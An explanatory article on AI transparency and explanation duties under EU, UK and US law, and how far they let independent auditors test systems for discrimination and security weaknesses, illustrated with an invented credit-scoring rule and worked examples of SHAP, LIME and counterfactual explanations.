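# AI transparency and explainability requirements, and whether they let outsiders audit for bias and security

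## Transparency, explanation and audit

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or a visa. Developers fit many of these systems to records of past cases, and the people affected often cannot inspect the resulting rule because it is too complicated or confidential. Legislators in Brussels, New York City and elsewhere have responded with transparency requirements, which are legal duties to disclose facts about an AI system, its use or its results to the public, a customer, an affected person or an authority. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, which uses it to make decisions.

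Many people expect transparency requirements to make outside audits possible. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes the usual view that transparency opens the "black box" so that auditors can look inside, and criticizes how often discussions of audits conflate them with transparency. Whether transparency leads to effective audits is an open question, which depends on what an outside auditor can establish about discrimination and security weaknesses from the material these requirements produce.

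### A lender's scoring rule

A small invented case helps to keep the terms apart. A lender scores each applicant on income, debt and a postcode index that is higher where more minority residents live. All three inputs are standardised, so that 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation above the average. The rule is

score = 2 × income − 1 × debt − 2 × postcode index

and the lender approves everyone who scores above zero. An applicant with income 0.5, debt 0.2 and postcode index 0.6 scores 1.0 − 0.2 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the lender refuses her. If she lived where the index is −0.6, with the same income and the same debt, she would score 2.0 and get the loan.

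The formula does not use race, which is a protected attribute (a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination). However, the postcode index is a proxy, an input that is not a protected attribute but is correlated with one. Suppose half the applicants belong to the minority, incomes and debts follow the same bell curve in both groups, and the postcode index averages 0.5 among minority applicants and −0.5 among the rest. The lender then approves about 36% of minority applicants and 64% of the others, although the two groups are equally able to repay, judging by income and debt.

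Proxies are rarely easy to spot. When the law firm Relman Colfax monitored the AI lending company Upstart under an agreement with two advocacy groups, it tested whether individual variables stood in for race or national origin. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021), one of the two groups, reported that this analysis could not rule out proxies because variables can act as a proxy in combination. In its final report, Relman Colfax (2024) still had no quantitative evidence of close proxies, but it found approval disparities for Black applicants. An auditor who inspects only a model's inputs may therefore miss disparities that measuring its results would reveal.

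### Four things called transparency

The word "transparency" covers at least four things that the lender might provide.

| Kind of transparency | What the lender provides | What someone can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that AI is used | A notice on the application form that software scores applicants | Whether an automated system took part in the decision |
| Documentation of the system | A file on the inputs, the training records and the lender's own tests | How the lender built and checked the system, if the file is accurate and current |
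| Explanation of one decision | A letter stating that the postcode index lowered the score by 1.2 | Why the system refused this applicant |
| Access for testing | A way to submit invented applications and see the results | How the system treats cases that the auditor chooses |

Legal and technical writing tends to group transparency, explanation and audit together. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for instance, divides the transparency that the European Union's AI law requires into explainability, traceability with documentation, and disclosure of AI use. The list omits access to run tests, which an auditor would probably ask for first.

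An explanation states why a system gave a particular output in a particular case. The refused applicant's letter is a good explanation because it truthfully tells her why she was denied the loan, but it contains no approval rates. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) defines a system as transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that the person's legitimate questions can be answered from its structure. The paper applies this definition to a recruitment tool that a municipality was about to adopt. A candidate wants to know why she was rejected, a recruiter how the scores were produced, and an auditor whether all candidates are treated equally. On this view, it makes little sense to call a system transparent without specifying to whom and about what. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the recipient would understand the answer, which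 may be the candidate's main difficulty.

Documentation of how a developer built a system is only suggestive evidence of how the finished system behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that the same training data or procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Documents can also go out of date as the system changes, as *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) notes. But they can reveal choices that an outsider would struggle to infer from outputs. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, where around 2017 the ranking formula gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Someone reading the formula at the time might have questioned that weighting, which amplified emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

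Testing can also work without the other kinds of transparency. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed against set standards, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. If the lender kept its formula secret but let an auditor submit a few thousand invented applications, the auditor could measure the effect of the postcode index quite well.

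### External audits, in-house tests and inspections

An external audit is a structured test of a system against stated criteria by someone who neither built it nor uses it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) describes a well-known case, "Gender Shades", in which two researchers ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through three companies' commercial face-analysis services and compared each service's guess at gender with the known label. The services misclassified darker-skinned women most often. The researchers needed only a labelled set of photographs and the ability to submit them, not access to anyone's code.

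An audit's stated criteria matter as much as its independence. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in how often COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly marked people as likely to reoffend. The developer answered that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the case to show that both claims can hold on the same data because they rely on different definitions of fairness. According to *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, an audit without an agreed standard can offer advice but no assurance.

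Writers disagree about who counts as external. Cen and Alur call an auditor external if the audited organisation hires it and a "third party" if it does not. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reserve "external" for people with no contract with the audited organisation, and add that oversight by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as an audit. The definition above covers both hired firms and uninvited journalists. It leaves open how financially independent the auditor is of the company and how much the auditor can see, which may range from everything for a paid consultant to almost nothing for a newspaper. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) treats the auditor's level of access as a separate dimension.

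A company's own testers normally have the most access. They can read the code and examine the training data, which they need to do to find the cause of a fault and repair it. But they work for the company whose product they are judging, and as Verma and colleagues observe, outsiders seldom learn the results. An external auditor has to convince people who do not trust the company. To do that in the lender's case, the auditor needs test queries or a set of real decisions, some way of knowing each applicant's group, and grounds for believing that the system under test is the one in use.

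An inspection by a public authority has a wider scope because it checks compliance with the law, which applies to more than the model. The UK regulators want to know how an algorithm fits into the whole decision process, including any human review before the final decision. If a loan officer overrules a tenth of the model's refusals, mostly for applicants she finds well-spoken, some of the discrimination comes from her, and testing the model will not detect it. The Ada Lovelace Institute stresses that such an inspection needs the company's cooperation or legal powers to compel it.

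Outsiders have examined lenders' models both through state enforcement and by agreement. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, which had allegedly failed to mitigate the risk that its AI underwriting would harm non-white and non-citizen applicants (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The attorney general relied partly on the lender's own algorithms to establish the disparities, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *Alternative Commercial Finance Monthly* (2025). Relman Colfax, by contrast, monitored Upstart by agreement. It identified an alternative model that it believed would probably have been viable and would have caused fewer disparities for Black applicants. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the arrangement ended in deadlock, according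 to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024).

### Levels of access

Auditors describe their access to a system mostly in terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adopted the first three terms below and added the last. A query is one input that an auditor sends to a system, together with the output it returns.

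- Black-box access is the ability to send queries and see outputs, and nothing more.
- Grey-box access is black-box access plus some internal information, such as raw scores or some internal activations (the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an output).
- White-box access is full access to a model's parameters and internal activations, including the ability to retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access is access to code, training data, documentation, logs and internal test results.

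With black-box access to the lender's system, an auditor submits applications and sees only "approve" or "refuse". With grey-box access, the auditor also sees the score, here −0.4, which is enough to reveal nearly everything about a rule this simple. An auditor who knows that the rule is a weighted sum can recover it with four queries, one with every input at zero and one for each input set to 1 while the others stay at zero. White-box access would show the weights 2, −1 and −2 directly. The auditor would still need the development records to find out why the lender put postcodes into the formula.

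Access labels are not used consistently. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that some people use "white-box access" even when an auditor can see only a model's raw score, before it is converted into a probability, and not the model's parameters. Readers of an audit report should therefore check what the auditors could actually do. Auditors ask for more access and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) call this dispute unresolved in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

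### Averages and worst cases

Bias between groups is mostly a property of averages. Goyal and colleagues measure it in a standard way, as the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, and note that nobody can estimate such a quantity from a single query. An auditor can estimate it from many queries. With 200 decisions from each group, an auditor of the lender would expect a gap in approval rates of about 28 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 9 points. A single unusual decision would change a group's approval rate by only half a point.

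Averages across a large group can hide unfair treatment within it. *Average Individual Fairness* (Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2019) gives the example of a society split evenly between men and women and between blue and green people. A classifier that jails all blue men and all green women, and nobody else, has equal false positive rates by sex and by colour. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) similarly shows that equal treatment of a group as a whole does not imply equal treatment of the subsets within it. A lender that refuses someone because of her race has wronged her whatever the averages are. Auditors can measure smaller groups, but they need more data for each.

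Auditing for security is different from auditing for bias because an attacker chooses the input. Suppose the lender's software mistakenly approves anyone who types one peculiar entry in the debt field, and one ordinary application in a million contains that entry by accident. The 400 decisions that were enough to measure the approval gap would have about a 0.04% chance of including it, while an attacker who knows the entry needs to use it only once to be approved.

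Small changes can also be enough. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, so slightly that it looks innocent, to make a model misclassify it. The applicant who scored −0.4 would get her loan if she shifted each of her three inputs by just over 0.08 in the helpful direction, since the weights add up to 5 and 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. An applicant who scored −0.01 would need to shift each input by only just over 0.002. The average shift needed across all applicants would not show how exposed the system is at its weakest point.

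Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, make the same criticism of the standard tests for image classifiers: a model that withstands attack on 90% of test images may be very easy to fool on some of the rest. They planted "canaries", training images with deliberately wrong labels, chosen because they seemed likely to lie near the model's decision boundary. After training, they searched for tiny changes to the canaries that would bring back the correct label. On a model with a common defence, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the images it was tried on, while the search succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries whose wrong labels the model had learned. This shows how weak a defended model can be on selected inputs even when its average looks tolerable, but it does not measure the risk to an ordinary image, because the researchers planted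 the canaries and picked them for fragility. The method also required white-box access and the freedom to alter the training data, far more than any reader of documentation has.

Publication also has different effects for bias and security. The lender can publish its approval rates by group without making discrimination any easier, but if it describes the faulty debt field before repairing it, attackers learn what to enter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, argues for this reason among others that public transparency cannot by itself justify trust. It proposes that independent experts examine legitimately confidential details under secure conditions and publish their conclusions. Anyone drafting a security disclosure duty therefore has to decide who receives the information as well as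 what it contains.

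## What the law requires to be disclosed, and to whom

Legislators designed the main disclosure laws to inform particular audiences, such as a rejected applicant, a company that buys a hiring tool, or a regulator. For each duty, an auditor needs to know what the organisation must disclose, who receives it, when the duty takes effect, and whether someone independent can obtain the information.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

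The European Union's AI Act (2024) puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, credit scoring, public benefits and migration. Others are built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Some lighter duties kept their original date of 2 August 2026. They include telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and notifying them of emotion recognition, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

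For many systems the delay is longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in use before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but those for private organisations have no final deadline. The lender from the earlier example could start using its scoring rule in November 2027 and have no obligations under these provisions for as long as it left the design unchanged.

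The technical documentation is the fullest record of a covered system. It must describe the main design choices, training data, test procedures and cybersecurity measures. It must also give the metrics the provider used for "potentially discriminatory impacts", with signed and dated test reports. An auditor of either bias or security would want nearly all of this, but only national authorities and notified bodies, which are organisations that member states designate to assess products, have a right to see it. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, and the amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of at most €150 million.

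High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask for them. An auditor who arrives a year after a disputed decision may find that the logs no longer exist. The Act lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, so a lender's logs might not include the inputs behind each score.

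The instructions for use are easier to get. Providers write them for deployers and must state the system's accuracy, its known limits, its level of cybersecurity and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for specific groups of people. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems must also register each system in a public EU database, with a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and attach the instructions. Entries for policing and migration systems go into a closed section, and entries for critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. Public authorities that deploy a system add a summary of their assessment of its impact on fundamental rights. A private lender must also make this assessment, but it reports the results only to the market surveillance authority.

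A provider can also decide that its system, although built for a listed use, poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. The European Commission wanted to end the registration of these exempted systems. The European Parliament and Council kept it but removed two of the required items, including the short summary of why the provider considers its system exempt. National authorities can still request the full reasoning. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for member states' delegates, points out that an outsider who suspects a provider of misusing the exemption can lodge a complaint. However, the outsider will have less information to base it on.

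### Who checks the provider's work

Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A hiring, credit or benefits system needs no outside assessment before it goes on the market. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Even their providers can choose self-assessment if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to show compliance. AI built into a product follows the assessment procedure in the law covering that product, which may involve an outside body. The technical documentation of a credit-scoring system may therefore go unread outside the company until an authority asks for it.

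A market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, may demand full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. It can obtain the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found those tests insufficient.

The amended AI Act gives equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights less direct access to companies' documentation than the original did. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these bodies could previously request documentation themselves and had only to inform the market surveillance authority. They must now request it from that authority, which obtains it from the company if necessary, but they can get it in machine-readable form and without undue delay. They also keep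 any powers they have under other laws. The new process depends on authorities that some countries had not yet appointed. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that in the summer of 2026 only a limited number of member states had notified the Commission of their official contact point.

One new provision lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. It can do so only for the systems it supervises itself, mainly those built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model and those inside very large online platforms. It generally does not supervise systems that banks provide under financial supervision. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an auditor working for it could not simply pass the evidence to someone suing under discrimination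 law.

### Bias testing without a finished yardstick

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them, but it sets no metric or threshold. The European Commission asked the European standards organisations to fill in the details, and two of them, CEN and CENELEC, began work on a standard for managing bias (draft prEN 18283). In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council were still citing late standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties. Harmonised standards are also voluntary, and the Commission told delegates that providers can comply without them. Two lenders could therefore measure bias in different ways and both declare that they comply, which leaves an external auditor without agreed criteria.

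The law also restricts access to the personal data needed to test for bias. Testers usually need to know each person's group, but EU law treats ethnic origin as a special category of data that organisations may not normally process. The amended Act lets providers and deployers process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, they must not let "other parties" access the data, and they must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions make it very hard for an outside auditor to repeat the company's own test. The auditor could still ask the company for summary figures, or test for differences by sex, which is not a special category.

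### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people who consider that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the deployer must have based it on the output of a stand-alone high-risk system other than one for critical infrastructure. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

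Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it. But the amendment postponed the rules that define a high-risk system. The European Commission explained in its slides that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 has no practical effect before then. The slides concerned the proposal, but the final law postpones the same three sections of the Act, so the reasoning still holds and the right becomes usable on 2 December 2027. The exemption for older systems seems to limit the right further. As worded, it covers deployers as well as providers, which would leave someone refused by an old, unchanged system without an Article 86 claim.

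### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has provided an older right to an explanation since May 2018. People subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "solely" excludes many decisions in which an official or loan officer has a real say, which Article 86 of the AI Act would cover. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

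The Court of Justice considered what the right entitles someone to in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and relied on trade secrecy to withhold more. The score it disclosed indicated very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

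The Vienna court that had to enforce her right appointed an expert, who listed what the company should hand over: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The company would also supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after, so that she could check its answer. An auditor could have used the formula to learn how the system worked, and the list of scores to help check whether the company actually used that formula.

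The Court of Justice did not adopt the list. It held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that a national court could accept an account of how much a change in the personal data would have changed the result. It also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference the national court found between the actual profiling and the score the company had disclosed.

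The invented lender might adequately answer that the applicant would have got the loan if her postcode index had been below 0.4 instead of 0.6. She can understand that and perhaps contest it. The full formula would mean less to most applicants, but an auditor could use it to calculate every applicant's score. The ruling is a sensible reading of a right meant to help individuals challenge decisions, but it also shows why that right is a poor substitute for giving auditors access.

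The Court held that trade secret claims must be weighed case by case. A company that believes an answer would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance. The ruling makes it harder for companies to use secrecy as a blanket reason for refusing access, but the first outsider to see the information is still an official or a judge. An auditor would see it only if one of them appointed the auditor as an expert, as happened in Vienna, or allowed wider disclosure.

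Applicants are free to share the answers they receive, so an auditor could ask several hundred of them to pool their letters. The letters might reveal a suspicious factor or an inconsistent explanation, but they would not yield reliable approval rates, since people who feel wronged are more likely to volunteer. Collecting them may also become harder. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, and some companies would probably try to apply this to requests made for an audit. The proposal is part of a wider digital package. Legislators separated the AI amendment from that package, and the rest was not yet law when the amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

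### Audits and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including risks to the right to non-discrimination. Every year they must pay an independent organisation to audit their compliance. They must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The Act restricts what other business the auditors may do with the platform and forbids fees that depend on the result. The platform must then publish the audit report.

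A national regulator can approve, or "vet", researchers who are independent of commercial interests and can keep data secure, and then require a platform to give them data for studying systemic risks. The detailed rules for these requests have applied since 29 October 2025. Vetted researchers must publish their results free of charge.

Even under this law, a platform may ask the regulator to change a data request that would create significant vulnerabilities in its service, and it may remove information that would create such vulnerabilities from the published audit report. Evidence of discrimination can therefore reach the public more easily than evidence of an exploitable weakness. These restrictions are reasonable for the same reason as in the example of the lender's faulty debt field, but they leave readers relying on the auditor's conclusions.

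These rules cover few of the decisions in this inventory. LinkedIn is a designated platform, so the rules can apply to its ranking of job advertisements, but they don't apply to an ordinary lender, employer or benefits office. The European Parliament and Council named a designated platform's risk assessments and audits as the starting point for assessing any AI system within it. They did not extend that kind of audit to high-risk systems elsewhere.

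### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

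The duty still applies when a model is hard to interpret. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rules, stated that lenders may not use algorithms too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The hypothetical lender would have to name the applicant's location as a reason, which would at least alert an auditor to a possible proxy, but it would not have to disclose how much location counted or how other applicants fared. In November 2025 the Bureau moved to drop from Regulation B the "effects test", under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results. The refusal notice is a separate duty, but an auditor who finds unequal results may have a harder time getting a federal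 regulator to act on them.

Another American law, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, is more useful to outsiders, although it isn't specific to AI. It requires many mortgage lenders to report each application, and the government publishes most of the data, including the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision. Anyone can use these records to calculate approval rates by group. The public version leaves out credit scores, which lenders often cite to explain disparities. Most other consumer loans have no comparable public records, and Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race.

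### California's rules on automated decisions

California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, credit and health care. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use it must notify people beforehand and, with exceptions, let them opt out. If a person asks, the business must also explain the system's logic and how it used the output to reach its decision about them, though it may withhold trade secrets. Much loan application data falls outside the rules, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that is subject to the federal financial privacy statute.

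The same rules require risk assessments and, for many larger businesses, yearly cybersecurity audits. Businesses start sending the agency summary information about their risk assessments in April 2028, and must produce the full reports if the agency or the attorney general demands them. The first cybersecurity audits are due the same month for businesses with more than $100 million in revenue, and smaller businesses follow over the next two years. The auditor may be an employee who is independent of the work being audited, and the business sends the agency a certificate of completion, not the report. The audits cover how the business protects personal information in general and need not test whether its scoring model can be fooled.

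Separate employment rules from California's civil rights regulator, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The rules do not make the data public, but it should still exist if a rejected candidate sues.

### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act and replaced it with a narrower law. The 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to carry out regular impact assessments and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general. The state delayed the act, and xAI, an AI company, sued to block it. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which removes all three requirements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado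 AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the firm noted that an injunction in xAI's case could delay it. It applies where an automated system "materially influences" decisions in areas such as employment, lending, insurance or public benefits, including many that a human finally makes. Developers must give deployers documentation on the system's intended uses, known limitations and risks, and the categories of training data. Deployers must tell people that they use the system. After an adverse outcome, deployers have 30 days to explain the decision, the system's role in it and how to request more information. People can also ask for corrections to inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to review the decision. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years.

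Affected people arguably gain from the change, since they receive clear notices and the wider definition of an adverse outcome includes materially worse prices. Outside auditors mostly lose only the summaries that the old law required companies to post on their websites, because the impact assessments would have gone to the attorney general on request, not to the public. The attorney general loses more, because he could have asked every deployer for an analysis of discrimination risk under the old law, while a deployer can comply fully with the new one without making any such analysis. Only he can enforce the new law, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. People can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws.

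### Which duties serve an outside auditor

The table lists the duties in the order they appear above. "Through the person" means that the auditor gets the information only if someone affected by the decision passes it on.

| Duty | What is disclosed | Who receives it | Applies from | Can an independent auditor get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: technical documentation | Design, data, tests, security measures | Authorities, notified bodies | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (in products) | Only by agreement or appointment |
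| EU AI Act: logs | Events during operation | Authorities on request | Same dates | Only by agreement or appointment |
| EU AI Act: instructions for use | Accuracy, limits, some results by group | Deployers | Same dates | Yes, for most stand-alone systems, through the public database |
| EU AI Act: registration | Purpose, inputs, brief account of the logic | The public, with exceptions | In practice 2 December 2027 | Yes |
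| EU AI Act: access to data and source code | Training and test data; code as a last resort | Authorities | In practice, same dates as documentation | Only by appointment |
| EU AI Act: Article 86 | The system's role and main elements of a decision | Affected person | In practice 2 December 2027 | Through the person |
| GDPR: logic involved | Procedure and principles applied to a person's data | Affected person | May 2018 | Through the person |
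| Digital Services Act: yearly audit | All relevant data and premises | Auditor whom the platform pays | In force | Yes, if hired; others can read the report |
| Digital Services Act: research data | Data for studying systemic risks | Vetted researchers | October 2025 | Yes, if vetted |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act: refusal notice | Principal reasons | Applicant | In force | Through the person |
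| Home Mortgage Disclosure Act | Individual applications and outcomes | The public | In force | Yes, without credit scores |
| California: notice and access | Use of the system, its logic, its part in a decision | Affected person | 1 January 2027 | Through the person |
| California: risk assessments | Summary information; full reports on demand | Privacy agency, attorney general | First filings April 2028 | No |
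| Colorado: developer documentation | Uses, limitations, categories of training data | Deployers | 1 January 2027 | Only by agreement |
| Colorado: notice and explanation | Use of the system, its role in an adverse outcome | Affected person | 1 January 2027 | Through the person |

The 15 duties support the claim that most of these laws serve somebody other than the outside auditor. Five are owed to affected people, four to authorities, two to deployers and two to the public. Only the remaining two, both in the Digital Services Act, name an independent auditor or researcher as the recipient. This count gives a one-line registry entry the same weight as a full training dataset, but weighting the duties by usefulness would strengthen the claim, because authorities receive the most informative material. New York City's Local Law 144 is a local exception, since it requires independent bias audits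 of hiring tools and publication of the results.

Outside auditors can sometimes get information that the law requires to be disclosed only to others. Applicants share their letters, authorities hire experts, and plaintiffs obtain documents in lawsuits. The expert in Vienna came close to getting a scoring formula disclosed. But each of these routes depends on someone else's decision, and most start with a complaint about a known harm. An auditor who wants to check a system that nobody has complained about has only the public material, which in Europe will be mainly a registry entry and the provider's own account of the system's accuracy.

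The gap is wider for security. Descriptions of security measures go to authorities. A manufacturer can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products. Outside the Digital Services Act, none of the duties in the table gives an independent auditor the right to submit test cases to a system.

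## What an explanation of one decision shows

How much an auditor can learn from letters explaining decisions to applicants depends on how the organisation produced the explanations, because every common method leaves the organisation some choices.

### How organisations produce explanations

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, calls a model interpretable if someone with enough expertise can follow its workings directly. An interpretable model, such as the lender's scoring formula, hardly needs a separate explanation. A large neural network is not interpretable, so developers use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output.

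The simplest explanation is a reason code, a stock phrase such as "debt too high" that American lenders put in refusal notices. To choose the phrases, a lender typically works out how many points the applicant lost on each factor compared with a benchmark, then lists the factors with the largest losses. The official commentary on Regulation B allows more than one benchmark, including the average for all applicants and the average for those who only just passed.

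A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for an output. For a model that is a weighted sum, like the lender's, the formula is

contribution of an input = weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

The reference values describe the person the method compares the applicant with. The contributions add up to the difference between the two people's scores.

SHAP, one of the most popular attribution methods, extends this idea to models whose inputs interact. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should share the winnings from a joint effort. The method starts with none of the applicant's values filled in, adds them one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each input causes. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula, which in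 plain notation is

contribution of input j = sum over every set S of the other inputs of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. Suppose a model outputs 1 if income is high and debt is low, and 0 otherwise. The applicant passes both tests and the reference person fails both. Whichever input comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets half the credit. In a weighted sum, the order makes no difference. If the method fills in the missing inputs independently of the known ones, SHAP gives the same result as the simple formula above, with the average of some reference dataset as the reference point.

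LIME, another popular method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant and runs them through the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the applicant, and presents the fitted weights as the explanation. If the lender applied a basic version of LIME to its score, it would get weights of 2, −1 and −2 for every applicant.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. For a rejected applicant, a program searches for altered inputs that the model would approve and picks the set closest to the original. Someone has to define "closest", for instance as the fewest inputs changed or the shortest total distance.

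### Two true explanations of one refusal

An applicant to the same lender has an average income (0), high debt (1) and an average postcode index (0). Her score is −1, so the lender refuses her. The table explains the refusal by comparing her with the average applicant, at (0, 0, 0), and with a typical approved applicant, at (1, −0.5, −0.5), who scores 3.5.

| Input | Weight | Her value | Contribution, compared with the average applicant | Contribution, compared with a typical approved applicant |
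|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Debt | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Postcode index | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | | −1 | −4.5 |

If we compare the refused applicant with the average applicant, her debt explains the whole refusal. If we compare her with a typical approved applicant, her income is the main reason, and her postcode also lowers her score by a point. Both explanations are true, because the first explains why she scored below average and the second explains why she scored below people who get loans. But an auditor who saw only the first comparison would not learn that the model uses postcodes.

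The lender has a similar choice of counterfactuals. The applicant would have got the loan with an income just above 0.5, a debt just below 0, or a postcode index just below −0.5. Each of these changes a single input, so a lender that prefers the fewest changes can pick any of them. If it prefers the shortest straight-line distance, it should tell her to raise her income by 0.22 and lower her debt by 0.11 and her postcode index by 0.22.

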